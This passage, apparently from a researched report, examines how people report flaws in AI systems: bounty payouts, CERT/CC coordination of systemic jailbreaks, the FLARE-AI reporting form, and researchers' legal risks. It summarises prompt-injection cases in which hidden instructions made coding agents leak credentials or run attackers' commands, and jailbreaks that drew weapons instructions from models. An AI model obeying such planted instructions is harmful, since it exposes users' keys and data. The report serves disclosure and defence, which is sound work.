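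The fifth problem is that the evidence of a flaw may itself be illegal. A finder normally attaches the output to prove the flaw, but if an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, merely possessing or sending the image may be a crime, whatever the finder's reasons. In the survey's comparison, only AIID gives guidance on this, although Longpre and colleagues note that Google directs such reports to its channel for illegal content. A form could reduce the risk with one question at the start and a warning not to attach anything.

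### What happens after submission

Companies say much more about how quickly they will reply to a report than about how quickly they will fix the flaw. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a security report within three business days, and OpenAI (2025) aims for the same. When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in April 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that it was accepting or rejecting reports within two hours on average. That figure is a poor guide to how long a finder waits now, because it comes from launch week, when only 14 vulnerabilities had been accepted.

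Google has published the most useful figure on outcomes. In the first year after it began rewarding people who reported flaws in its generative AI products, it received more than 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to act on the problem. The rate was similar across all of Google's reward programmes, which suggests that AI reports weren't unusually bad. The figure is a weaker guide to model flaws in general, because Google excluded jailbreaks and many other content problems from the start.

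Some of the remaining reports may have described real flaws. Google said its staff sometimes couldn't reproduce the behaviour even from a well-written report with a clear video. They couldn't tell whether they were making a mistake, the finder was wrong, or the flaw appeared only once in a hundred tries and they should keep going.

OpenAI's figures include the number of vulnerabilities rewarded but not the number of reports received. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, its security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by late March 2026. That is about 12 a month since the bounty opened. The average payment over the previous three months was $590.95, the news site DIGIT reported a few days later. The average in launch week was $1,287.50, but a single payment of $6,500 made up more than a third of that week's total.

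The new safety bounty has paid for far fewer flaws. DIGIT found two rewards in the programme's first few days, averaging $500. By the time the Effective Altruism Forum essay appeared, the total was six and the recent average had fallen to the $250 minimum. OpenAI announced the programme in March 2026, so the low total is less striking than the essay suggests by dating the start to July 2025. The essay says the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but also considers that few people know about the programme or that OpenAI rejects too many reports. Outsiders can't tell which is right because OpenAI doesn't publish what it rejected or why.

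Google paid a little over $50,000 for reports of AI flaws in the first year and more than $890,000 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. The 2025 amount was still only about 5% of what it paid for bugs of all kinds.

A small group may have received a large part of the money. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025, which produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. The average was about $5,700 per report, compared with roughly $360 in the programme's first year. By October 2025, Google had paid just over $430,000 in total for AI flaws. If that total includes the event, Google awarded nearly all of the money up to then over a few days in Tokyo. Selected experts with Google's attention probably find better bugs, but other finders can learn little from those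 earnings about what to expect.

Contests sometimes produce clearer numbers than permanent programmes. In February 2025 Anthropic invited people to jailbreak Claude through eight levels of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams shared $55,000, and one passed every level with a universal jailbreak. The contest showed that the defences could fail and that breaking them took much effort. It doesn't show how Anthropic handles an unexpected report sent by email.

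### Do paid reports end without a public notice?

Researchers complain that companies sometimes pay for a flaw report and then tell nobody about the flaw. In one case, the security researcher Aonan Guan attacked AI agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft that ran inside GitHub Actions, a service that automates tasks for software projects hosted on Microsoft's GitHub. Guan used prompt injection to extract the keys and tokens that programs use to log in to other services. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, all three companies paid him, but none issued an advisory or a CVE identifier.

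SecurityWeek reports that Google paid $1,337, GitHub $500 and Anthropic $100, although Anthropic had classified the problem as critical and taken some measures against it. Anthropic's rules from May 2026 may help explain its payment. They offer $100 for reports that lead the company to describe a risk in its documentation, and they usually treat flaws in GitHub Actions as less important than flaws in core products. Neither news report confirms that Anthropic applied these rules to Guan.

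GitHub called the issue a known architectural limitation, which resembles NVIDIA's argument against CVEs for models. But project owners, and especially people running older versions, still needed a warning so that they could protect themselves, for instance by keeping valuable keys away from the agent.

OpenAI assigns CVE identifiers for its own products, but its written policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour. It also generally doesn't request identifiers for flaws on its own servers, and reserves them for important, exploitable vulnerabilities, mainly in software that it distributes. This makes some sense, since customers have nothing to install when OpenAI repairs its own server, though they might still want to know if their data had been exposed before the repair. The policy wouldn't justify silence in a case like Guan's, where customers ran the vulnerable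 software in their own projects.

Companies do publish some such flaws. One in Claude Code let an attacker who could add text to the agent's input read a file and send its contents over the network without the user's approval. The flaw has a CVE record, reproduced by NIST, with a severity score of 7.1 out of 10. Anthropic published it even though the company had already forced old versions to update and users no longer had to do anything. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package* lists others.

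A more recent case is even closer to Guan's. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers showed that instructions in a GitHub issue, a public message about a project, could make Claude Code run an attacker's commands and expose login credentials. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic released several patches and eventually assigned the flaw CVE-2026-54316. Anthropic had become a numbering authority on 28 July, according to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). That status removes one possible cause of delay but leaves more of the decision about assigning a CVE number to Anthropic.

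These cases suggest that a flaw is more likely to get a public record when it is in software that customers install and a patch can fix it. A flaw in the model's behaviour, or in a service that only the company runs, is more likely to end with a private thank-you and perhaps a payment. There are too few cases to show how common either result is.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have the data but don't publish what share of paid reports end with an advisory or a CVE identifier, or how long a fix usually takes after a report. Google didn't update its one-in-six figure in its review of 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published no equivalent. Nobody publishes how many people report bad model behaviour by email or feedback button, how often those reports lead to changes, or whether the next version of the model still has the same flaw. Outsiders can count public advisories, but they can't work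 out how many flaws stayed private without knowing the number of valid reports.

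## Who warns the other developers when one flaw affects many models?

Whoever finds the flaw usually has to warn the other developers. A company that receives a report tends to look only at its own product, and companies rarely seem to pass reports on to competitors. A flaw shared by six models may therefore remain in five of them after one developer has fixed it.

Products and models share flaws for two main reasons. Many products run on the same model, so a weakness in that model may appear in all of them. Models from different companies can also share a weakness, because developers train them on much of the same public text, use similar designs, and teach them to refuse harmful requests in similar ways that may well leave the same gaps.

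A flaw in one model doesn't always transfer to another, and when it does, it may work much less often. The hidden line in the supplier's proposal might work on one assistant in one run out of three and on another in one run out of fifty. To rule out a 2% success rate, a finder would need about 150 trials on each assistant, all without a success. Testing eight commercial assistants would therefore take about 1,200 trials and an account for each one. The companies can run these tests far more easily, but someone has to tell them about the flaw first.

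AI researchers asked Longpre and colleagues several times where to report flaws that affected more than one developer. The answer was often several places, each with its own form. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a responsible researcher might want to tell a dozen organisations, and that filling in the forms could take a day or more. Many researchers tell only one developer or nobody, according to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel).

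Finders who try to notify every affected developer will get different responses. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) sorted 264 vendors by their stance on AI vulnerabilities. Of these, 46 took active steps to clarify their stance, 103 had restrictive policies and 115 did not address AI vulnerabilities.

Developers also have little to gain from warning a competitor, because they would be admitting that their own model had the flaw and saving the competitor some work. This is a good reason to make an organization that doesn't sell models responsible for warning developers.

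### How CERT/CC handles a case with many vendors

CERT/CC already does this job for software. It runs its cases on VINCE (the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), a web platform that CISA uses too. Idaho National Laboratory, which handles disclosure cases in support of CISA, also prefers to contact finders and vendors through VINCE, according to *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026). The laboratory's analysts first check existing CVEs and old cases to make sure a reported flaw is new.

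CERT/CC emails a vendor when it adds the vendor to a case, according to its *Case Handling*, and the vendor can then read the case on VINCE. The vendors, the finder and the analysts write in one shared discussion. Anyone who joins late can see the earlier posts, so nobody has to explain the flaw again. Participants can write privately to CERT/CC but not to each other. The finder may be absent from the discussion because some finders choose not to open an account and others leave no contact details, according to CERT/CC's *For Vendors*.

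CERT/CC asks each vendor whether the flaw affects its product and requests a statement. According to CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions*, the other participants can see the answer and the statement before publication, and the public can see them afterwards. If a vendor denies having the flaw, its competitors can therefore see the denial, and often so can the finder, who may have evidence that the denial is wrong.

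CERT/CC agrees on an embargo with the finder and the original vendor. If possible, CERT/CC and that vendor then privately share the patch with companies that build on the product. The vendor and the finder can comment on a draft of the public note. CERT/CC publishes the note after 45 days or another agreed time, and includes any vendor statements word for word.

This process works best when one vendor can write a patch for everyone. If several models have the same flaw because their training was similar, there is no patch to share, so each developer has to find its own remedy, and some will take longer than others.

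CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks, reported by different people, that each worked on many services with almost the same wording. The note lists eight services affected by the first and seven by the second, with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on both lists. CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days to prepare but X only 17. Microsoft's Copilot is also on both lists, but the vendor record has no entry for Microsoft.

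The record contains only one company statement, from DeepSeek. DeepSeek thanked the finder but called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The record lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, although the note names it among the affected services. CERT/CC lists the other six companies' status as unknown and reports receiving no statement from them. Elsewhere in the note, however, it says that various vendors had made statements and changed their services. Some may have replied privately, but customers can't tell from the note which companies fixed what.

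CERT/CC warned seven competing companies about jailbreaks, which OpenAI's bounty programme, for example, doesn't accept. Few finders could have reached all seven alone. CERT/CC couldn't make the companies respond publicly, and they may have had less reason to because it considered the jailbreaks low severity on their own.

Other AI cases from early 2025 were closer to ordinary software work because each concerned a single product that its maintainers could change. CERT/CC published notes on PandasAI, a data analysis tool that could run an attacker's code after a prompt injection, and on bugs in PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models.

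The institute that houses CERT/CC also launched an AI Security Incident Response Team in August 2023 for AI systems used by defence and national security organisations. Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill described its first months in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024). They regarded AI vulnerabilities as cyber vulnerabilities and thought existing security processes should be adapted for them. But they found that the complexity of AI systems made problems harder to rank and diagnose, and that the tools for finding vulnerabilities weren't ready. McIlvenny expected at least 20% of the team's structure to change.

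These were early impressions, and the team counted traditional software bugs as well as weaknesses in models. Their view that existing processes can be adapted is more convincing for software bugs than for model weaknesses. In July 2026 McIlvenny told Carnegie Mellon University that many AI flaws had probably gone unreported because there was no formal structure.

### The proposal for a coordination centre

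*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Longpre, Appel, McIlvenny and 31 others, proposes a separate AI Disclosure Coordination Center and a standard flaw report. The finder would name the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, say which policy it violates, and add tags that help the recipient judge its urgency. If the flaw concerns a model's output, the finder would also say how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts, so that the vendor knows how many times to try those prompts.

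The centre would pass these reports to everyone who might have to act:

- companies that supply training data
- developers of the affected AI systems
- sites that host or distribute models
- developers of apps built on the models
- government agencies
- the public, after a delay

The long list makes sense because these organisations can respond to the same flaw in different ways. In the case of the supplier's proposal, the model's developer could retrain the model, while the company selling the assistant could restrict its permissions. A site that hosts a downloadable model could warn people about the flaw. For sensitive flaws, the centre would also set the publication date and help settle requests for more time.

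The proposal covers more than security. Longpre and Appel mention bad mental health advice and sexual images made without consent as examples of harm AI systems already cause. CERT/CC would probably not treat the first as a vulnerability.

The centre might struggle to work out whom to warn. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that companies often build models into products without telling the public, which makes it hard to list everyone who needs a report. A developer that sells access to its model can contact its customers, so the centre could ask it to forward a warning, but nobody has a complete list of everyone who has downloaded an open model.

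Longpre and Appel's summary of the proposal doesn't name an organisation to run the centre. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* reported that the team was in talks with partners about a pilot. CERT/CC is the obvious candidate because it has a working platform and, according to Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated vulnerabilities since 1988. But it would have to take on flaws unrelated to security, and its work depends partly on sponsorship from CISA, which might put off foreign developers. In the 2025 case, however, the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only one with a statement in the record.

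An industry body could also run the centre. Developers might share more with an organisation they controlled, but finders would have reason to worry that it would delay embarrassing reports. The proposed AI-ISAC could circulate security warnings, but Longpre and Appel want the centre to do more than that.

### FLARE-AI's single form

Some of the same people then built FLARE-AI, a tool for writing and sending the reports. Zhu and colleagues released it on 1 July 2026 as an open-source demo that accepts reports about any general-purpose AI system.

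The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could someone with bad intent use it, and does it involve child sexual abuse material? The first two answers determine the report's type: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. A finder who had tested the hidden line only on their own files would answer no to the first question and yes to the second, which would make the flaw a vulnerability.

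If the answer to the third question is yes, FLARE-AI doesn't accept the report and tells the finder which authorities to contact. This keeps people from sending illegal images, but the tool also won't warn other developers whose models may produce the same material. Some child safety experts had suggested a second, sanitised report that would name the model without including evidence.

The remaining questions depend on earlier answers. For example, questions about an attacker's methods appear only if misuse is plausible. Once the finder selects a product, the form displays the company policies the flaw may violate. Longpre and colleagues report six required fields, or six to eight in an appendix, and a maximum of 30 fields. The required fields cover basics such as the affected system, the type of flaw, a description and its impact. Optional fields include steps to reproduce the flaw, how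 often it occurs and when the finder intends to publish it.

At the end, FLARE-AI suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should see the report, and the finder chooses which of them receive it. The finder can also download the report without sending it to anyone.

The tool saves the report as JSON-LD, a text format that labels each piece of information so that other software can read it. A program at CERT/CC could then copy the affected system and the planned publication date into CERT/CC's own form. Longpre and colleagues also designed the reports to be compatible with CVE records and the AI Vulnerability Database. Smaller developers may still have to read reports by hand, because large organisations will find it easier to connect their systems to FLARE-AI.

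### Short forms or detailed reports?

The design came out of the 2025 consultation with 49 experts. The largest group was 14 academic researchers. Nine came from AI developers, three from bug bounty platforms and four from coordination bodies, including two from CERT/CC. Most of the organisations were in North America or Europe.

People who report flaws warned that a long form with many required fields would discourage others from reporting, but recipients kept asking for more information. Developers wanted to identify the exact session so they could find its logs. Some wanted the finder's country because of their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. Coordinators wanted to know who else had already received the report.

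Some of these requests are hard for an outsider to meet. Academic researchers noted that a finder often can't know whether a flaw came from the training data or from the instructions a company adds to its model. Longpre and colleagues let people answer "unknown" to questions that need specialist knowledge, and made most of the form optional.

This is a sensible compromise, but it moves some of the work from the finder to the recipient. Because the model version and contact details are both optional, a developer may receive six short answers that don't identify the version and have no way to ask for it. Such a report is still more useful than none, as long as the developer doesn't receive thousands of them.

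Other changes were small but probably useful. The form now asks about "potential policy violations" because the original wording, "policy violations", could sound like an admission of wrongdoing by the finder. It also asks separately about harm to individuals and to society, since a model that flatters users may do little damage in one conversation but a great deal across millions.

### How much work does it save?

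Suppose a finder discovers that the same hidden line makes AI agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI leak a user's email, and wants to report it to all three companies, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database (AIID). According to the survey by Longpre and colleagues, Anthropic's form has 5 required fields, Google's has 8 or 9, OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has 4, CERT/CC's has 13 and AIID's has 7. The five forms have 37 or 38 required fields in total, compared with 6 on FLARE-AI's single form.

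The finder will probably save less than five-sixths of the time, because an email address counts as one field and so does a description that takes an hour to write. Finders can copy that description from one form to the next, and the testing takes as long whichever form they use. Anyone who wants to be paid may also have to submit the flaw through the company's own bounty programme. Finders save more time on working out where to send the report, which a count of fields doesn't measure.

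In July 2026 FLARE-AI could send reports directly only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, so the finder couldn't yet count on it to deliver all five. For the others, it produced a list of recipients and a file that the finder had to send, and some recipients might still insist on their own form. Zhu and colleagues were working with developers, coordinators and databases to finish connecting them to the tool. Longpre and colleagues left it to future research to measure whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

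VINCE was one of the channels already connected, according to Carnegie Mellon University. That connection matters more than one to any single developer, because CERT/CC can contact all the affected vendors if it decides that a report warrants it. But finders could already reach CERT/CC by filling in its 13 required fields, so FLARE-AI mainly helps people who hadn't heard of CERT/CC or whose flaw isn't a security problem. People reporting non-security flaws depend much more on the direct connections that weren't finished.

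### Leaks and floods of reports

Sending a report to more organisations also gives more people a chance to leak it. Longpre and colleagues recognise that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default. It also sends technical details to developers but only public information to incident databases. This reduces the danger of a break-in at FLARE-AI but does little about a leak from one of a dozen recipients.

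A finder can state a planned publication date on the form, but recipients don't have to keep to it. If one of them publishes early, attackers can use the flaw against the customers of every developer that hasn't fixed it. CERT/CC has no legal power over most vendors, but its analysts can bring them into one discussion and negotiate a date. For a dangerous flaw, a careful finder might send the report only to CERT/CC and the affected developers, and tell the public databases later. FLARE-AI preselects recipients, including databases, so the finder should check the list before sending the report.

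An easier form may also bring in more bad reports. Some of the security researchers in the consultation expected a flood of reports that differed only slightly in their prompts or outputs. A similar flood had already led curl to close its bounty. The researchers suggested software to recognise reports with the same meaning, but Longpre and colleagues don't list this among their major design changes.

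Sending one report to many organisations could make this worse, since a worthless report sent to twelve of them wastes time at each one. Standard fields would help them sort reports and send each one to the right department. But someone still has to check whether the flaw is real, and for a model that can take dozens or hundreds of trials.

A staffed centre could do these trials once, discard the bad reports and forward the rest. FLARE-AI can't do this on its own. CERT/CC's experts already review vulnerability reports before contacting vendors, so it may be best to send reports of transferable security flaws there first. Extending this review to bias or harmful advice would require funding for more staff with different expertise.

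## What legal risk does a person who reports a flaw run?

Most of the legal risk comes from testing the model rather than reporting the flaw. Someone who tries the hidden line from the supplier's proposal 150 times is attacking a commercial product, and may break its terms of service with each attempt. Companies rarely seem to sue over this, and federal prosecutors have instructions not to charge people for good-faith security research. Researchers are more likely to lose their accounts, and most of the promises companies make to them don't mention that.

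### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has, and it allows some victims to sue. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must try to avoid harming anyone. They must also use what they learn mainly to make that kind of device or online service, or its users, safer.

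Under the same policy, breaking an access rule in a website's terms of service is not enough for a federal charge. Prosecutors concentrate on people who had no right to use the computer at all, or who knew that part of it was off limits and accessed that part anyway, for example to read other users' email.

A researcher who types a jailbreak into their own account is unlikely to face prosecution. The risk is higher for someone who plants a hidden instruction in a stranger's file and makes the stranger's AI assistant send email, because they have accessed another person's data. They would have to show that they met the Justice Department's definition of good faith. That definition covers security flaws, so it is a poor fit for testing a hiring model for bias, but such a test usually violates at most the terms of service.

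The policy doesn't protect someone who finds a flaw and then extorts the owner, even if they claim to be doing research. It also applies only to criminal charges, so companies can still bring civil suits, as Mondaq points out.

It is unclear how a court would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to prompts. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled for a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for money, because he was entitled to use the database. The court did not decide whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can. If a contract can, a company might argue that its terms put the model's forbidden answers off limits. If only technical barriers count, a judge would have to decide whether training a model to refuse creates one.

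### Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act

Section 1201 prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. One exemption already covers good-faith security research, but AI researchers feared it didn't extend to studies of bias or harmful output. A petitioner asked for a new exemption, and the Hacking Policy Council, a group of technology and security companies, supported a broader version.

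In October 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended against exempting researchers who test AI systems from the ban on circumventing access controls, mainly because they probably didn't need the exemption. The office considered three kinds of barrier that the researchers had described.

Some researchers open a new account after a ban. They still log in with a valid password, and most district courts have held that using valid credentials, even without permission, is not circumvention.

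**Rate limits** cap the number of requests a user can send in a given time. Researchers get around them by spacing out their requests. This is closer to obeying the limit than to breaking it, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do it. Some researchers also switch internet addresses, which the office thought was probably not circumvention either.

A jailbreak prompt goes through the same filters and model as any other prompt, and gets a forbidden answer because of its wording. The researcher doesn't decrypt or disable anything. A nearly infinite variety of ordinary prompts also gets through, so the safeguards, unlike a lock, don't require a key.

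The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, agreed with most of this but still wanted the exemption. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives its model, would be circumvention. Circumvention means acting without the copyright owner's authority, so a researcher runs less legal risk if the company has invited such attempts, as Google's reward programme did in some cases. Someone who tests the model of a company with no such programme can't rely on that authority.

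The decision is reassuring for people who test models through prompts, but it isn't a court ruling. The court cases it relies on concern passwords and blocked web traffic, and the office limited its conclusions to the evidence it had received. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that other techniques, such as breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security, may still be illegal under section 1201.

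Researchers also failed to show that section 1201 was stopping their work. According to the Federal Register (2024), the Copyright Office recommends an exemption only if the evidence shows that the conditions are more likely than not met. The Hacking Policy Council (2024) argued that the many signatures on an open letter showed widespread concern among researchers about the lack of protection. But the office wanted examples of projects that people had abandoned because of section 1201, and found none. Such projects are hard to document because people rarely publish research they abandoned. The office was also cautious because an exemption might wrongly imply that everyone outside it was breaking the law.

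### Terms of service and account bans

Companies can ban a user without going to court. OpenAI says it deactivates accounts for violations of its usage policies or terms of service. X's terms from January 2026 expressly forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection meant to override safety controls, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). X could try to sue someone for breaking these terms, but closing the account is quicker and cheaper.

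A ban can be serious for researchers who need the account for other work. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre said that researchers also worry about their chances of getting a job at the company. The Copyright Office concluded that the real obstacle to this research was companies' control over their own services, and that the Office had no power to remove that obstacle.

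In one of the two cases in the office's record, the image-generator company Midjourney twice banned Southen, a co-author of an article on AI and visual plagiarism, after he first reported his results. He opened two more accounts to finish the work, but Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. It also changed its terms to warn that trying to violate others' intellectual property could lead to legal action or a permanent ban. The office found no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201 claim.

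In the other case, researchers testing jailbreaks on several chatbots could run only limited experiments on Baidu's Ernie, because repeated failed attempts led to account suspensions. They reported no trouble testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The office listed several other studies that also ran without trouble, so bans are far from automatic, though researchers who lost access early may never have published.

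Users may learn little about why they were banned, as a more recent case shows. In October 2026 OpenAI disabled the ChatGPT account of a security researcher known as log4j for "Cyber Abuse", according to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*. The researcher had written about taking control of a 2025 Samsung television to find out what data it collected, but denied using OpenAI's products to find or exploit vulnerabilities. By 28 October OpenAI hadn't confirmed which activity had led to the ban. Log4j wasn't testing ChatGPT, so even a broad safe harbour for AI research might not have helped.

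Kiến Thức advises banned users to appeal rather than open a new account, because doing so may break the rules again and harm the appeal. Southen finished his project by opening new accounts, which was probably legal under section 1201 but could make a ban harder to reverse.

### Material that is illegal to possess

A researcher's good intentions offer much less protection if a model produces sexual images of children. Federal law has no general exception for research, and it covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from real ones. The person must have knowingly possessed the image, so this is not strict liability, although people sometimes call it that. The law allows a narrow defence for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them.

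The Hacking Policy Council gave synthetic child abuse material as an example of what researchers might need to test for. The exemption it wanted would have removed only the risk under section 1201. A developer's safe harbour wouldn't protect a tester who saved such images as evidence either, because a developer can't waive criminal law.

### What companies promise researchers

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models, the large models behind many AI products, comprehensively protected outside researchers. HackerOne has since introduced a safe harbour for AI research, which companies on its platform can adopt. The table compares it with the promises of two developers and with GitHub's promise for ordinary software.

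| Safe harbour | Flaws covered | Legal action | Account bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public bounty (May 2026) | Flaws in infrastructure and code; jailbreaks are out of scope | None, if Anthropic decides the researcher acted in good faith | No promise |
| OpenAI, security bounty (November 2025) | Vulnerabilities, and research on model behaviour | Safe harbour for research that follows the policy | No promise in the rules of engagement |
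| HackerOne, AI safe harbour (2026) | Unintended outputs, safety bypasses and other model behaviour | None from companies that adopt it | Not mentioned |
| GitHub, bug bounty | Software vulnerabilities | None for accidental or good-faith violations | Limited exemption from site policies |

Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow its bounty rules in good faith, but reserves the right to decide who has done so. It also requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws, which weakens the promise because they need it most when it is unclear whether their testing was legal. The promise does not cover people on US sanctions lists or residents of sanctioned countries.

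Anthropic asks people to email it jailbreaks, and someone who does could argue that it invited the report. But its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes adversarial testing of its models, so the safe harbour doesn't clearly cover the testing that produced the report.

OpenAI goes further by extending its safe harbour to model-behaviour research that follows its policy, although it excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty. The policy also takes precedence over OpenAI's other agreements, which could help a researcher whose test broke the terms of service. But it limits testing to systems that are in scope, so a cautious researcher might still wonder whether the safe harbour covers jailbreaks. OpenAI's general disclosure page doesn't settle this, because it only refers readers to the bounty rules.

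Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) warn in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that excluding jailbreaks from disclosure programmes can leave researchers unsure whether they have any protection. They report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have.

HackerOne launched its AI safe harbour in January (HackerOne, 2026). Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it was meant to build on the Justice Department's 2022 policy. New programmes get HackerOne's older safe harbour for software research by default, but have to opt in to the AI version. Opting in doesn't change which reports a company accepts, so a company could promise not to sue over a jailbreak and still refuse to consider a report of it.

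HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and not to withdraw protection afterwards. The "sole determination" wording in Anthropic's bounty rules conflicts with the first part of this advice.

None of the AI developers' promises in the table clearly rules out banning a researcher. GitHub comes closest, with a limited exemption from its site policies for bounty research that AI developers could copy. GitHub also promises not to give a researcher's name to another company without written permission, which matters because one company's promise doesn't stop another from suing.

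Researchers get clearer permission if they apply to a private programme such as Anthropic's jailbreak bounty. OpenAI (2026) asks applicants to its biology bounty for their name, affiliation and experience, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such agreements create a new legal risk, because a participant who warns another developer that a jailbreak also works on its model might be breaking a contract.

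### Proposals to protect researchers

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. They noted that Congress encourages companies to protect security researchers but had not done the same for AI safety researchers. The Copyright Office also suggested that Congress might want to act.

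Longpre has also proposed a voluntary commitment by AI companies. Under the version from Longpre and Appel, a company would take no legal action unless it had evidence that a researcher had broken its rules of engagement. This evidence requirement makes it better for researchers than Anthropic's wording. Bugcrowd published similar arguments by a co-founder of disclose.io, the project whose standard legal language OpenAI adapted for its policy.

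A company's voluntary promise could take effect immediately and cover account bans, but the company could rewrite it later. Congress could bar anyone from suing over good-faith research. Protecting researchers' accounts by law would be harder because it would force companies to serve customers they distrust.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't propose legal immunity. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, an AI safety research non-profit, and has found jailbreaks himself. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. They ask developers for four changes:

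- non-disclosure agreements that let researchers warn governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period
- a published standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert
- reporting channels that stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm
- regular sharing of jailbreaks and remedies between developers

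Later, an independent clearinghouse would check researchers' identities and grade their reports. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and pay rewards with money from the developers.

The proposal draws partly on Barton-Cooper's experience. In October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore such reports because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence. That is plausible, but having too few staff to handle the reports would explain the lack of response equally well.

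These changes would reduce the contractual risk for people who join private programmes. They would do less for someone who tests a model outside such a programme, because asking for harmful output would still violate most developers' usage policies. Developers that joined the clearinghouse would also have to promise not to ban the people who report to it.

### Would a safe harbour protect attackers?

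An attacker could claim to be a researcher. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. A researcher and a terrorist may type the same prompt, and the company may not be able to tell from its logs which of them typed it.

ACT, an association of app makers that opposed the copyright exemption, similarly argued that the proposal didn't properly define the research it would allow. Other opponents, groups that license copy protection, feared that it would cover Blu-ray players because manufacturers were putting AI in them. The Copyright Office found that many of these objections no longer applied once it narrowed the exemption to generative AI that people use online. Careful wording can therefore solve part of the problem, but it doesn't help anyone tell what a user intends.

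Rules of engagement are a good answer to the objection in the case of prompt injection. OpenAI requires researchers to use only their own accounts, leave other people's data alone and report vulnerabilities promptly, partly so that it can tell researchers from attackers. Under these rules, a researcher can test the hidden line on their own files. An attacker could do the same, but would lose the protection by using the line against someone else.

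The rules work less well when a model explains how to make a weapon, because the harm may be done as soon as the user reads the answer in their own account. An attacker could follow every rule, copy the instructions and report the jailbreak the next day, and would still have the instructions even if the company fixed the jailbreak.

Prior registration helps more here, because the company knows who is testing and can set the questions in advance, as Anthropic does in its jailbreak bounty. Its public bounty has fewer requirements, but participants must still include their HackerOne username in each request, which makes their tests easier to recognise. Registration makes misuse easier to trace, although it doesn't prove that someone is honest.

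Requiring registration for every kind of flaw would be a mistake. An office worker who notices the hidden line by accident can't register beforehand, and some finders have good reasons to stay anonymous. HackerOne recommends protecting all good-faith research by default, because tying protection to a sign-up leaves it unclear whether earlier work is covered. A reasonable compromise would be to protect most research that follows the rules and require registration only for tests that could produce dangerous instructions.

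A company can promise not to sue researchers and still stop an attack, but it may not be able to promise never to suspend their accounts, because it might have to suspend an account before it knows who is using it. It could instead promise to restore the account promptly if the user turns out to have followed the rules. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already accept appeals, but Kiến Thức reports that they have published no common deadline for deciding them.

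## When should flaws and failures be made public?

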